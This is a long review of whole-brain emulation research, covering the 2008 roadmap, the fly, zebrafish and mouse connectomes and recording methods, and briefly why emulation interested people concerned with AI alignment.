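# Brain Mapping and Brain Simulation Linked to Whole-Brain Emulation: What They Have Produced and What They Mean for AI Alignment

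## What whole-brain emulation is and what it would require

The goal of whole-brain emulation is to run a particular brain on a computer by reproducing the internal processes that cause its behaviour, neuron by neuron, closely enough that the model behaves as the brain would. The work towards it is mostly in neuroscience, microscopy and computing, but some of the interest comes from people who worry about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

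Brains work through neurons, cells that carry electrical signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons on its branching fibres. In most animals, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the total is high enough. The spike travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions between neurons. There the neuron releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes.

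### The 2008 roadmap

The modern programme dates from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that followed a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The report proposed three stages: scan one brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a sufficiently powerful computer.

They took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by copying its low-level operations. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results. A footnote states this mathematically. Suppose a brain is in state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I, and changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X(t) and rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving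 the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

A strict reading of this standard may rule out emulating brains. Two copies of a chaotic system diverge if their starting states differ even slightly, and as few as three neurons can form a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires a model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. Nobody could then in practice distinguish the model's behaviour from something the original brain might have done.

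Sandberg and Bostrom assume, among other things, that nobody needs to understand how a brain thinks in order to emulate it. A complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another should be enough. They also assume "scale separation", which means that below some level of detail, small events stop mattering individually and a simpler summary can replace them. For instance, a computer emulator can ignore individual electrical currents and track only bits. They accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such cut-off.

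In 2007, researchers could only guess where the cut-off lies, and the question remains unsettled. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed it somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track ion channels, metabolites and neurotransmitters. Two thought emulation might have to represent the states and positions of protein complexes, at least at first.

Sandberg and Bostrom also ranked degrees of success. The lowest levels are a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts. Neither counts as emulation, and even a complete connectome belongs at these levels. The next level is a model that produces recognisable brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state. It is followed by a model with the full range of behaviour and learning of its species, and then by a model that resembles one individual's brain more than any other.

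### Simulation, emulation and the diary

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and kept the 2008 distinction, which they illustrate with a diary. A language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary would imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly as long as the questions stayed close to what the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

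Usage is looser outside the report. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, that large language models are in a sense brain simulators. But in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Under the report's definition, that difference would not disqualify them, since a simulation only has to match outputs.

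Zanichelli and colleagues also set a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". They list its requirements most plainly in the report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single electrical unit without a shape;
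- run at the time scale of spikes.

The web edition defines "whole brain" as at least 95 per cent of both neurons and brain volume, while the full text defines it as at least 90 per cent of neurons.

The list sets a deliberately low minimum. A model that meets it is only a candidate, and researchers still have to measure how well its predictions match a real animal. The list does not mention plasticity, the change of synapses and neurons with experience, so a model could qualify without ever learning anything. In his essay, Schons sets a higher standard, arguing that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring due to activity, some cells other than neurons, and modulatory systems such as hormones. He says no existing model has all of these. Much of the disagreement over whether somebody has "emulated" an insect arises because some people use the first standard and others use the second.

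### Recording, mapping and running a model

Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities that emulation needs: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring after death, and running a model connected to a body. The 2008 list was scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating. Making recording a separate capability is probably the largest change in the programme. A model neuron has adjustable numbers, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how fast the cell recovers after firing. Researchers set these numbers mainly by fitting them to recordings, then check them against other recordings that were not used in the fitting.

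The body also matters because an animal's movements change what it senses next. Without a body, a brain model's output doesn't affect its later input. In a full test, simulated surroundings would provide the model's sensory input, its motor signals would move a simulated body, and researchers would compare the resulting behaviour with the animal's.

Computing power is a smaller problem than missing data. Schons estimates that the simplest kind of mouse-brain model would need about 20 graphics processors and a human one about 20,000, and that most of the delay would come from moving data in and out of memory. A single chip from the 1980s could run some 2,000 simple model neurons, several times the number in a worm. There is still no good emulation of the worm, which Schons attributes to missing data.

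Mapping has gone furthest of the three, with complete connectomes for a worm and for the fruit fly, and a falling cost per neuron. Recording lags well behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to separate single spikes. The closest results they found cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. Both come from calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow as calcium flows into them after they fire. It typically takes 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to follow events that last milliseconds.

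Voltage imaging avoids this delay by using proteins whose glow changes with the cell's voltage. Böhm, Wang and Kawashima (2026), in *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*, consider it the only workable way to record spikes from many neurons at once in larval zebrafish, because the animal is too small for electrode arrays. For the widest attempt among these recordings, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, built a microscope that scans most of the fish's brain 200.8 times a second. They obtained usable signals from between 12,935 and 19,039 probable neurons in each of the four fish they analysed, at best about a quarter of the roughly 78,000 in the brain.

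The technique has limits that matter for emulation. When Wang and colleagues recorded a single layer at 1,000 readings a second and then reduced the data to 200, about 30 per cent of the spikes disappeared. They had to paralyse the fish because tail twitches ruined the signal, so the recordings don't capture how the brain steers real swimming. Most trials lasted 35 seconds, and the glow had faded by half after about three and a half minutes. The technique is a large advance in speed, but it still falls far short of the 90 per cent mark.

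Schons reports that the best recordings of the worm capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls freely, because its head swings and its body twists faster than tracking software can follow. Single spikes are also an awkward measure of the worm's neural activity, since most of its neurons seem to use graded signals. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, a little over 1 per cent of the brain. Light scatters in thick tissue and strong illumination heats it, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Dead tissue avoids these limits because a laboratory can cut it into slices and spend years studying them.

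### The range of sizes

The counts below show how far the animals that researchers can map now are from the human brain. Most come from the web edition of the 2025 report. The fly figure is for the brain of one adult female. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, gives both that figure and the worm's 302.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume | Neurons compared with the fly |
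|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | 1/460 |
| Zebrafish larva | about 78,000 to 100,000 | not settled | 0.08 mm³ | about 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fruit fly, adult | 139,255 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ | 1 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | not settled | 1–1.5 million mm³ | 620,000 |

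Neuron counts for the fly depend on what the map includes. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report over 166,000 neurons for a male, but that map includes the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. Going from worm to fly multiplied the number of neurons by about 460. Going from fly to mouse would multiply it by about 500, and going from mouse to human by about 1,200.

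### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome records which neurons form synapses with each other and how many, but not how strong the signal is at each synapse. Modellers often estimate strength from the number or size of the synapses, and this has some support. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) note in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that size and cell type together predict a substantial part of the variation in response at some classes of synapse. But synapses that look alike can act differently, and a microscope image may not show whether a synapse is working or silent. Part of the difference comes from the receptors, the proteins on the receiving cell that detect the chemical signal. There are many types of receptor, and electron microscopy shows very little of them.

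Neurons also influence each other without chemical synapses. Gap junctions are pores that let current pass straight from one cell to the next, and a map of chemical synapses alone misses them. Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the sender has no synapse with, and hormones reach neurons from elsewhere in the body. The worm has only about 300 neurons but makes over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues (2023), who used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different paths from those the wiring predicted because of signalling outside synapses.

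Nobody has established how important glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are for emulation. A connectome also lacks plasticity, because it captures one moment in the life of one animal. It may contain traces of what the animal had learned, but not the rules by which the animal would have kept learning.

How many of these omissions matter is an empirical question, and researchers in the field take it seriously. Kording and colleagues write that FlyWire, the best-known map of the fly brain, omits key factors that determine when neurons fire. One co-author, Philip Shiu, built a widely used model of the fly brain from a wiring map.

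Kording and colleagues propose a translation system, learned from examples, that would take images of tissue with its molecules labelled and predict the missing numbers, with an estimate of uncertainty for each. To train it, a laboratory would stimulate a piece of living tissue, record the response, and then image the same piece in molecular detail. With enough such pairs, the system could fill in maps of brains that nobody can record. Suitable training data do not yet exist. They suggest the retina as a first trial, because its input is light and its output is spikes, and they accept that failure there would end the programme. If recording cannot reach whole mammalian brains, an emulation of one will need this method or something like it, because it will have to get most of its numbers from structure.

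### Why people concerned with AI risk took an interest

The introduction to the 2008 roadmap lists reasons for emulation from neuroscience, economics, "digital immortality" and philosophy, but safer AI is not among them. Elsewhere, Sandberg and Bostrom mention AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. The safety argument is that developers of an ordinary AI system have to instil acceptable values and then find out whether they succeeded, whereas an emulated person would start with human values and ways of thinking. Zanichelli and colleagues make a weaker claim, as one motive among several, that AI with an architecture like the brain's might be easier to align. Schons began working on emulation chiefly for safety reasons and is now less sure of them, given how fast AI is developing. Timing is the obvious difficulty, since the Allen Institute describes human emulation as likely a few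 decades away.

There are therefore two questions about the existing maps, models and simulated animals. The first is how much of this work people did for the sake of emulation, and how much neuroscience would have produced anyway. The second is whether the work can still help align advanced AI if that AI comes before any human emulation.

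## FlyWire and the wiring maps of the adult fly

The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal whose brain anyone has mapped completely at the level of synapses. FlyWire, a collaboration led since 2019 by two laboratories at Princeton University, produced the best-known map, which covers the brain of one seven-day-old female. *Nature* published the map in October 2024 with a set of companion papers. The main paper, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), reports 139,255 neurons, about 50 million synapses and more than 8,400 cell types.

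An earlier map, the "hemibrain", covered part of another female's brain. According to *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020), it contained about 25,000 neurons and took over 50 person-years to proofread. It left out most of the optic lobes, which process vision, and most of a region at the bottom of the brain that handles taste. That region also contains many branches of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Researchers could study circuits in the middle of the brain but could rarely follow a signal from a sense organ to the descending neurons.

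### From one brain to a wiring diagram

FlyWire began with images that another group had already made public. Zheng and colleagues, in Davi Bock's laboratory at Janelia Research Campus, chose one of several fly brains they had screened and cut it into slices about 40 nanometres thick. They imaged each slice with an electron microscope at 4 nanometres per pixel, so the images are ten times coarser in depth than across. The images also contain more artefacts than those from the slower and costlier ion-beam method used for the hemibrain. The hemibrain team had given both problems as reasons to avoid sliced tissue, but Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that better software now makes up for them.

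That software first had to align the images, because nobody can follow a thin fibre through a stack of photographs that don't line up. The Princeton group trained a neural network to predict how far each part of one image had shifted relative to the neighbouring image. The next stage was segmentation, which ideally gives every point inside one cell the same label. A second network marked the boundaries between cells, and a further step joined fragments that probably belonged together. In practice, the software sometimes fuses two neurons into one or breaks one neuron into pieces.

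Proofreading corrects these errors, and a brain of this size needs many people proofreading at once. FlyWire runs on CAVE, a system that stores the segmentation together with everyone's edits. Its core data structure, the ChunkedGraph, represents each cell as a network of small linked fragments. Proofreaders cut links to separate two neurons and add links to repair a broken one, so the software does not have to relabel the whole volume after each edit. CAVE also keeps the history of edits, so researchers can repeat an analysis on the map as it stood on an earlier date. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* also relied on the ChunkedGraph. According to *CAVE* (2025), proofreading an automatic segmentation is 10 to 100 times faster than tracing neurons by hand, and over 500 people have made more than 4 million edits on the system.

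At first, fly laboratories corrected the neurons they were studying. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge later worked through the rest, with paid proofreaders from two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and ariadne.ai in Switzerland. FlyWire also invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which volunteers trace neurons. Newcomers practised on a copy of the data and needed a coordinator's approval before they could edit the real map. The professionals each practised on an average of more than 200 cells. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate the total effort at 33 person-years.

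To check the result, Dorkenwald and colleagues put 826 neurons from the central brain through another round of proofreading. By volume, the original versions scored 99.2 per cent against the new ones. But that score gives little weight to a fly neuron's many fine twigs, which take up little space but receive most of its signals. The proofreaders had concentrated on the neurons' thick backbones, so the map attaches 93.7 per cent of the detected sending sites to proofread neurons but only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sites. Raising the second figure to 50 per cent would mean checking more than 700,000 further fragments, so the team expects improvement to come from better images and software.

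FlyWire's synapse detections came from another group, Buhmann and colleagues. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* (Péntek and colleagues, 2025) explains that Buhmann's team trained an artificial neural network to decide whether each point in the images lies on the receiving side of a synapse and, if so, to calculate an arrow pointing to the sending side. FlyWire laid these detections over the proofread neurons. The network learned from examples in only a few brain regions, and it performs worse on some cells, especially sensory neurons. It misses real synapses more often than it detects false ones. It also finds only chemical synapses, because the images are too coarse to identify gap junctions.

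A map of synapses doesn't show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners. To estimate this, Eckstein and colleagues trained software to predict each synapse's neurotransmitter from its appearance (*Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, 2024). FlyWire combines the predictions for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses into one answer. This assumes that each neuron releases only one of six transmitters, though some fly neurons are known to release more than one. Analysts then usually treat acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. Dorkenwald and colleagues consider the predictions highly accurate overall, but misidentifying one neuron's transmitter can reverse the sign of every connection that neuron makes.

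The last step was to sort neurons into types. In *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) scored how closely the shape of each FlyWire neuron matched neurons in the hemibrain, and compared the left side of the brain with the right. They started from the hemibrain's list of types and revised it where the two brains differed. Specialists and volunteers also added 133,700 labels to 114,209 neurons.

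The original imaging had swapped left and right. The error went unnoticed for years, until some members of the consortium saw that an asymmetric structure in the brain appeared on the wrong side. The team corrected the labels but could not flip the underlying images.

### Why the counts differ

Published figures for the fly brain's wiring range from 2.7 million to 130 million, largely because they measure different things. The software detected about 130 million synapses, of which 54.5 million join two proofread neurons. The paper's abstract rounds the smaller number to 50 million. In flies, one sending site usually faces several receiving cells, and FlyWire counts each sender-receiver pair as a separate synapse.

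A connection consists of all the synapses from one neuron to another, so if neuron A forms 71 synapses on neuron B, they count as one connection. The figure of 15 million connections in some accounts most likely includes every connection, even those with a single detected synapse. That would give an average of about 3.6 synapses per connection.

Dorkenwald and colleagues count only connections with at least five synapses, which leaves 2,700,513. They chose this threshold because one detected synapse may be an error, but five between the same two cells are unlikely to all be errors. Péntek and colleagues cite a claim by Buhmann's team that about 95 per cent of connections are correct after the weaker ones are removed. However, the threshold also removes real but weak connections, probably in large numbers. Counts also vary because FlyWire's synapse data come in two versions, as Dombrovski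 and colleagues (2025) point out in *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation*. Only one version filters detections by whether they coincide with a visible gap between the cells. Anyone building a model from the map therefore has to choose both a version and a threshold.

### What the map has revealed

About 85 per cent of the brain's neurons have all their synapses inside the brain. Such neurons make up three-quarters of the adult fly's nervous system, compared with 8 to 15 per cent of the worm's. Although the fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, a typical neuron of this kind has about as many partners as one in the worm. The median is 11 inputs and 13 outputs in the fly, compared with 10 and 19 in the worm.

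Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, treated the whole map as a graph, with neurons as points and connections of at least five synapses as arrows. They used an earlier snapshot with 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections, in which the optic lobes were about 80 per cent complete. Most of the missing cells were photoreceptors, and they did not expect adding them to change the brain-wide results. Throughout the brain, they found certain inhibitory neurons with two-way connections to large numbers of excitatory ones, so that excitation triggers inhibition that restrains it. Most regions contain one or a few very large inhibitory cells of their own, which neuroscientists think adjust the strength of local signals.

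The graph also has a "small world" structure, in which short paths join almost any two points. Dorkenwald and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated a signal spreading through the central brain from each of 12 groups of sensory neurons. At each step, a neuron's chance of joining the active set rose with the share of its inputs already in the set, and joining became certain when that share reached 30 per cent. Whichever sense the signal started from, nearly every neuron eventually joined, and neurons of the central complex, the fly's navigation centre, joined late. But the calculation ignores the difference between excitation and inhibition and doesn't model real timing. It measures how directly the wiring could carry a signal, but a real signal might die out along the way.

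Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal "parts list" and wiring diagram for a visual system*, classified every neuron that lies entirely within the right optic lobe. They counted connections with as few as two synapses, a lower threshold than for the rest of the brain. The fly's eye has about 800 facets, each feeding its own column of cells in the lobe. Earlier maps had covered only a column and its neighbours, so modellers had to assume that all columns were identical. The full map includes the cells that reach across many columns and shows how each type covers the whole field of view. Most types tile it regularly. A map of part of a lobe could not have shown the arrangement of one exception, LPi14, which has exactly two cells per lobe that fit together like jigsaw pieces.

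Dorkenwald and colleagues also used the map to propose how a reflex that keeps the fly level might work. Besides its two large eyes, a fly has three simple ones on top of its head, the ocelli, which detect little more than brightness. Neuroscientists had long suspected that the ocelli help a flying insect stay level, but knew little about the wiring behind them. The team traced connections from 273 photoreceptors to a cluster of 63 neurons, and from there to descending neurons that control the head and body. Cells further along the pathway receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the opposite side, in closely matched amounts. If the fly tips over, one side receives more light than the other, the inhibition and excitation no longer match, and the circuit should roll the fly back towards the light. This prediction comes from anatomy, and an experimenter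 could test it by switching these neurons on or off in a living fly.

FlyWire lists more than a hundred papers that have used the map. Most are ordinary neuroscience, on subjects such as smell, sleep, feeding and courtship. The list includes a study by Sapkal and colleagues (2024) of how a walking fly stops in different situations, and Philip Shiu's model of the fly brain. Laboratories began using finished parts of the map well before it was complete, because FlyWire opened it to any fly researcher soon after the project began.

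### Joining the brain to the nerve cord

FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Dorkenwald and colleagues accept that one could reasonably decline to call such a map a "connectome". Other groups had mapped the cord, but in different flies, so anyone tracing a command from brain to leg had to match severed fibres between animals. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

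Wilson helped lead the project that closed the gap by mapping the brain and cord of one adult female in a single piece. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues) appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The team cut the tissue into 7,010 slices, collected them on tape that passes through an electron microscope, and then followed FlyWire's methods. Proofreading took 155 people about three and a half years. The map does not include muscles or organs, but the team worked out which neurons lead to which muscles, glands, gut regions and sense organs.

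With roughly 156,000 neurons, there are about 24 billion ordered pairs to compare. Bates and colleagues devised an "influence" score that a computer can calculate for all of them. The calculation injects a steady signal into one neuron and lets it spread until nothing changes. In outline, the activation r of neuron i is then

r_i = s_i + Σ_j w_ij r_j

where s_i is the injected signal and w_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, divided by all the synapses that neuron i receives. The score is the logarithm of the target's activation plus a constant that keeps it from going below zero. It falls steadily as the path from source to target gets longer. The sum treats inhibition exactly like excitation, so a high score means only that one neuron is well placed to affect another. Bates and colleagues warn that the scores do not demonstrate functional connections and cannot replace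 experiments.

They applied the score to the nervous system's outputs, the neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs. For most groups of output neurons, the strongest influence came from sensors in the same part of the body. The motor neurons of the pharynx, for example, were calculated to respond most strongly to sensors in the pharynx. When the pharynx moves, it stimulates those sensors, which closes a feedback loop. Weaker and longer pathways connect the loops. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the pharynx, perhaps to slow feeding as the crop fills.

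The fly has 1,316 descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, and 1,849 ascending neurons, which run from the cord to the brain. The descending neurons outnumber the fly's 1,031 output neurons, whereas a small set might be enough if, as on a traditional view, the brain gathered information, chose an action and sent a command down to the body. Bates and colleagues grouped the descending and ascending neurons by their connections and could link many of the groups to a behaviour such as walking, grooming or escape. The groups appear to recruit or suppress one another, which they compare to "subsumption architecture", a way of building robots in which simple control units can override each other without a central planner. On their account, the brain's centres for learning and navigation supervise some behaviours and are not needed for many others.

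Halting is an example of how the groups might interact. The descending neuron DNp38 receives touch signals from the body and antennae, and its connections suggest that it makes opposing muscles in all the legs contract together, which would stiffen the fly's stance. It also connects to an ascending neuron that inhibits a cell involved in starting to walk. A single threatening touch could therefore brace the legs and suppress walking at the same time.

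The evidence that the wiring forms local loops is strong. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* (2026), an earlier analysis of a male nerve cord, supports part of this picture, since it found that direct connections from descending neurons to motor neurons are infrequent. The claim about what controls behaviour is less secure, because function is independently known for only 9.3 per cent of the ascending and descending neurons and is inferred from connectivity for the others. Wilson also told The Transmitter that it is "kind of a mystery" how the brain's cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections. One possible explanation is that influence scores underrate pathways whose strength depends on timing or chemistry. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist at the University of Arizona who did not take part, cautioned that the anatomy may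 not always predict the actual connectivity or behaviour. According to The Transmitter, researchers have already documented mismatches between anatomical and functional maps in flies and worms.

The result makes a model of the brain alone look less adequate for emulation. If feedback through the body produces much of a fly's behaviour, a model without the nerve cord leaves out a large share of the control system, however accurately it models the brain.

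### A male fly, and what comparison shows

The other recent map covers a male fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) released it in the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, and *Cell* published the final version in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain describe the map as the product of a decade-long partnership between Janelia and Google. Berg and colleagues ran seven ion-beam microscopes, which capture equally fine detail in all three dimensions, for 13 months. The preprint reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types across the brain and nerve cord.

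| | FlyWire (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | Brain and cord (Bates and colleagues) | Male (Berg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | one female | one female | one male |
| Coverage | brain | brain and nerve cord | brain and nerve cord |
| Neurons | 139,255 | 155,916, some only roughly proofread | 166,691 |
| Resolution | 4 × 4 × 40 nm | 4 × 4 × 45 nm | 8 × 8 × 8 nm |
| Proofreading | 33 person-years | 38.6 person-years | 44 person-years |
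| Detected synapses with both ends on identified neurons | about 42% | 18% | 40% |

In all three maps, most detected synapses still lack an identified neuron at one end or the other. These losses affect weak connections most, while the strongest connections have so many synapses that they still appear in the maps. Dorkenwald and colleagues believe FlyWire captures nearly all connections of more than nine synapses. Berg and colleagues suggest that future projects report the share of synapses with both ends identified, since it is more useful than separate figures for sending and receiving sites.

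The male map made it possible to compare the sexes neuron by neuron. In the published abstract, Berg and colleagues count 8,069 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that differ in shape, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. The differences are concentrated in higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same. The differences also match known genetics. In the preprint, 89 per cent of the male-only neurons in the central brain are labelled for one or both of *fruitless* and *doublesex*, two genes that direct sexual development, compared with 6.4 per cent of the neurons common to both sexes.

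A small difference in wiring can apparently change a whole behaviour. Both sexes have vpoEN neurons, which respond to courtship song and have much the same shape in males and females. In females, they excite cells that open the vaginal plate for mating. Males don't have those cells, and their vpoEN neurons connect instead to a male-only type from a group that promotes courtship and aggression. A model could therefore reproduce well over 90 per cent of a fly's cell types and still respond to song like a fly of the other sex.

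The broad wiring plan appears to be similar across individual flies. Where FlyWire and the hemibrain overlap, they largely agree on the number of cells in each type and on the strong connections. The two flies differ about as much as the left and right sides of one fly. Cell classification is also becoming more stable. Schlegel and colleagues had to revise over 44 per cent of the hemibrain's cell types when they matched it to FlyWire, whereas Berg and colleagues revised the classification of about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons when they matched the male to FlyWire.

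Other differences are harder to interpret because each map comes from a different fly and has its own reconstruction errors. Berg and colleagues at first saw a general sex difference in the smell system, where the male's sensory neurons seemed to supply more of the input to the next layer of cells than the FlyWire female's did. But the hemibrain, which is also female, resembled the male, so the difference very probably came from how FlyWire's images were made and segmented. Without the hemibrain, they could have mistaken this for a real sex difference. They also found that males had more sensory neurons in four of 60 channels for smell, temperature and humidity, including three of the four known to detect sex pheromones. This pattern makes biological sense, but they acknowledge that two brains are too few for a statistical test.

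Each map covers only one brain, which limits emulation more than it limits most neuroscience. A biologist studying how flies see motion can use almost any healthy fly, and the agreement between maps justifies this. An emulation also has to capture what makes one fly's brain different from others. Some of the largest differences are in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, where certain connections looked almost random to the first researchers who studied them. A single map shows the result of this variation, but researchers cannot tell from it what the fly learned and what came from accidents of development, because they have no earlier map of the same animal.

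Bates and colleagues took an unusual first step towards solving this problem by choosing their fly for its behaviour. Before dissecting it, they let it walk through a Y-shaped maze for two hours. It turned right in 70 per cent of 582 choices, which put it at the 97th percentile for handedness among 1,095 flies. Something in the wiring may well cause this preference, but nobody can identify it from this map alone. Researchers would need maps of several more flies, including some that prefer to turn left.

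## Reconstructions of vertebrate brain tissue: zebrafish, mouse and human

None of the fly maps comes with a recording of the same fly's neural activity, so anyone who builds a model from them has to take its parameters from other animals or guess them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that datasets pairing wiring with activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. The largest comes from a mouse and covers about 0.2 per cent of the animal's brain.

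### Zebrafish larvae

The larval zebrafish is the vertebrate closest to having a complete connectome. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, laboratories had imaged several whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, software had segmented them, and proofreading was under way. Jain (2024) mentions in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* that Google's connectomics team and its partners had already published maps of parts of the larva's brain.

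The zebrafish matters to emulation because calcium imaging can already record most neurons in a living larva. A laboratory could therefore record one fish's whole brain and then map it, which isn't possible with a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies before anyone attempts a mammal. Researchers could then find out which biological details a model needs while the experiments are still affordable. A map of the whole fish brain would also include the hypothalamus and brainstem, which samples of mammalian cortex leave out.

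### Recording and mapping the same mouse

In 1979, Francis Crick cited the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request in neuroscience. The MICrONS consortium (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) made this request its target and published its main results in *Nature* in April 2025.

The work began at Baylor College of Medicine with one mouse, genetically modified for calcium imaging of its excitatory neurons. Over a week, researchers scanned its visual cortex 14 times, for about 84 minutes each time, while it watched videos with its head held still above a treadmill. Most of the footage was ten-second clips from films, sports videos and computer-generated journeys, and the rest was artificial moving patterns. Six clips appeared ten times in every scan so that the researchers could measure how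 reliably each neuron responded. They also tracked the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running. They aimed the microscope at the point where the primary visual cortex meets three higher visual areas, so that the block of tissue would contain connections between areas as well as within them.

They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. Staff watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have broken every fibre that crossed the gap. Five electron microscopes ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images, which a group at Princeton aligned and segmented. A knife change interrupted the cutting and split the data into two parts. All the proofreading so far has been in the larger part, which contains 65 per cent of the slices.

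*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* gives the final counts as an estimated 75,909 recorded neurons, more than 200,000 cells of all kinds and 524 million synapses. In hand-checked samples, the software found 89 per cent of the real synapses, and 96 per cent of its detections were correct.

The map is less complete than these totals suggest. Software traces dendrites, the branches that receive signals, very well, and it assigned 99 per cent of incoming synapses to the right cell. Axons, which carry signals away, are thinner and harder to follow. Only 1,433 neurons have proofread axons, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 84,000 neurons the team has separated in the larger part. For most of the others, researchers can see where signals arrive but often can't tell which neuron sent them.

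The team also had to find the recorded neurons again in the electron microscope images. Experts used cell bodies and branching blood vessels as landmarks and matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods gave the same match for 29,620 neurons, and those matches agreed with the experts' 89 per cent of the time. On that count, well under half of the recorded neurons can be located in the wiring map with reasonable confidence.

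In one worked example, a neuron with a fully proofread axon has 1,412 outgoing synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to a cell with an identified body, and 365 lead to a neuron whose activity was recorded. Earlier experiments could provide far less data on a single cortical neuron. But Crick asked for the firing of all the neurons, and MICrONS did not record the inhibitory ones or capture single spikes.

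### Which neurons connect to which

Earlier experiments had shown that excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex connect more often if they respond to similar stimuli. But these experiments mostly covered one layer of one area, and they left open whether similar neurons connect preferentially or only because they lie close together. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) addressed both limitations using 148 proofread neurons and the 4,811 recorded neurons they connect to.

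The researchers compared each sending neuron's synaptic partners with two other groups. The first group's dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the sending neuron's axon without forming a synapse. The second group was in the same region, but its dendrites never came that close. Similarity was measured by how strongly two neurons' responses to the same videos correlated. The synaptic partners were the most similar to the sending neuron, the first comparison group was less similar, and the second was the least. Axons therefore tend to run near cells with similar responses, and to form synapses with the more similar cells among those they pass. This held within and between areas, including for connections from higher areas back to the primary visual cortex.

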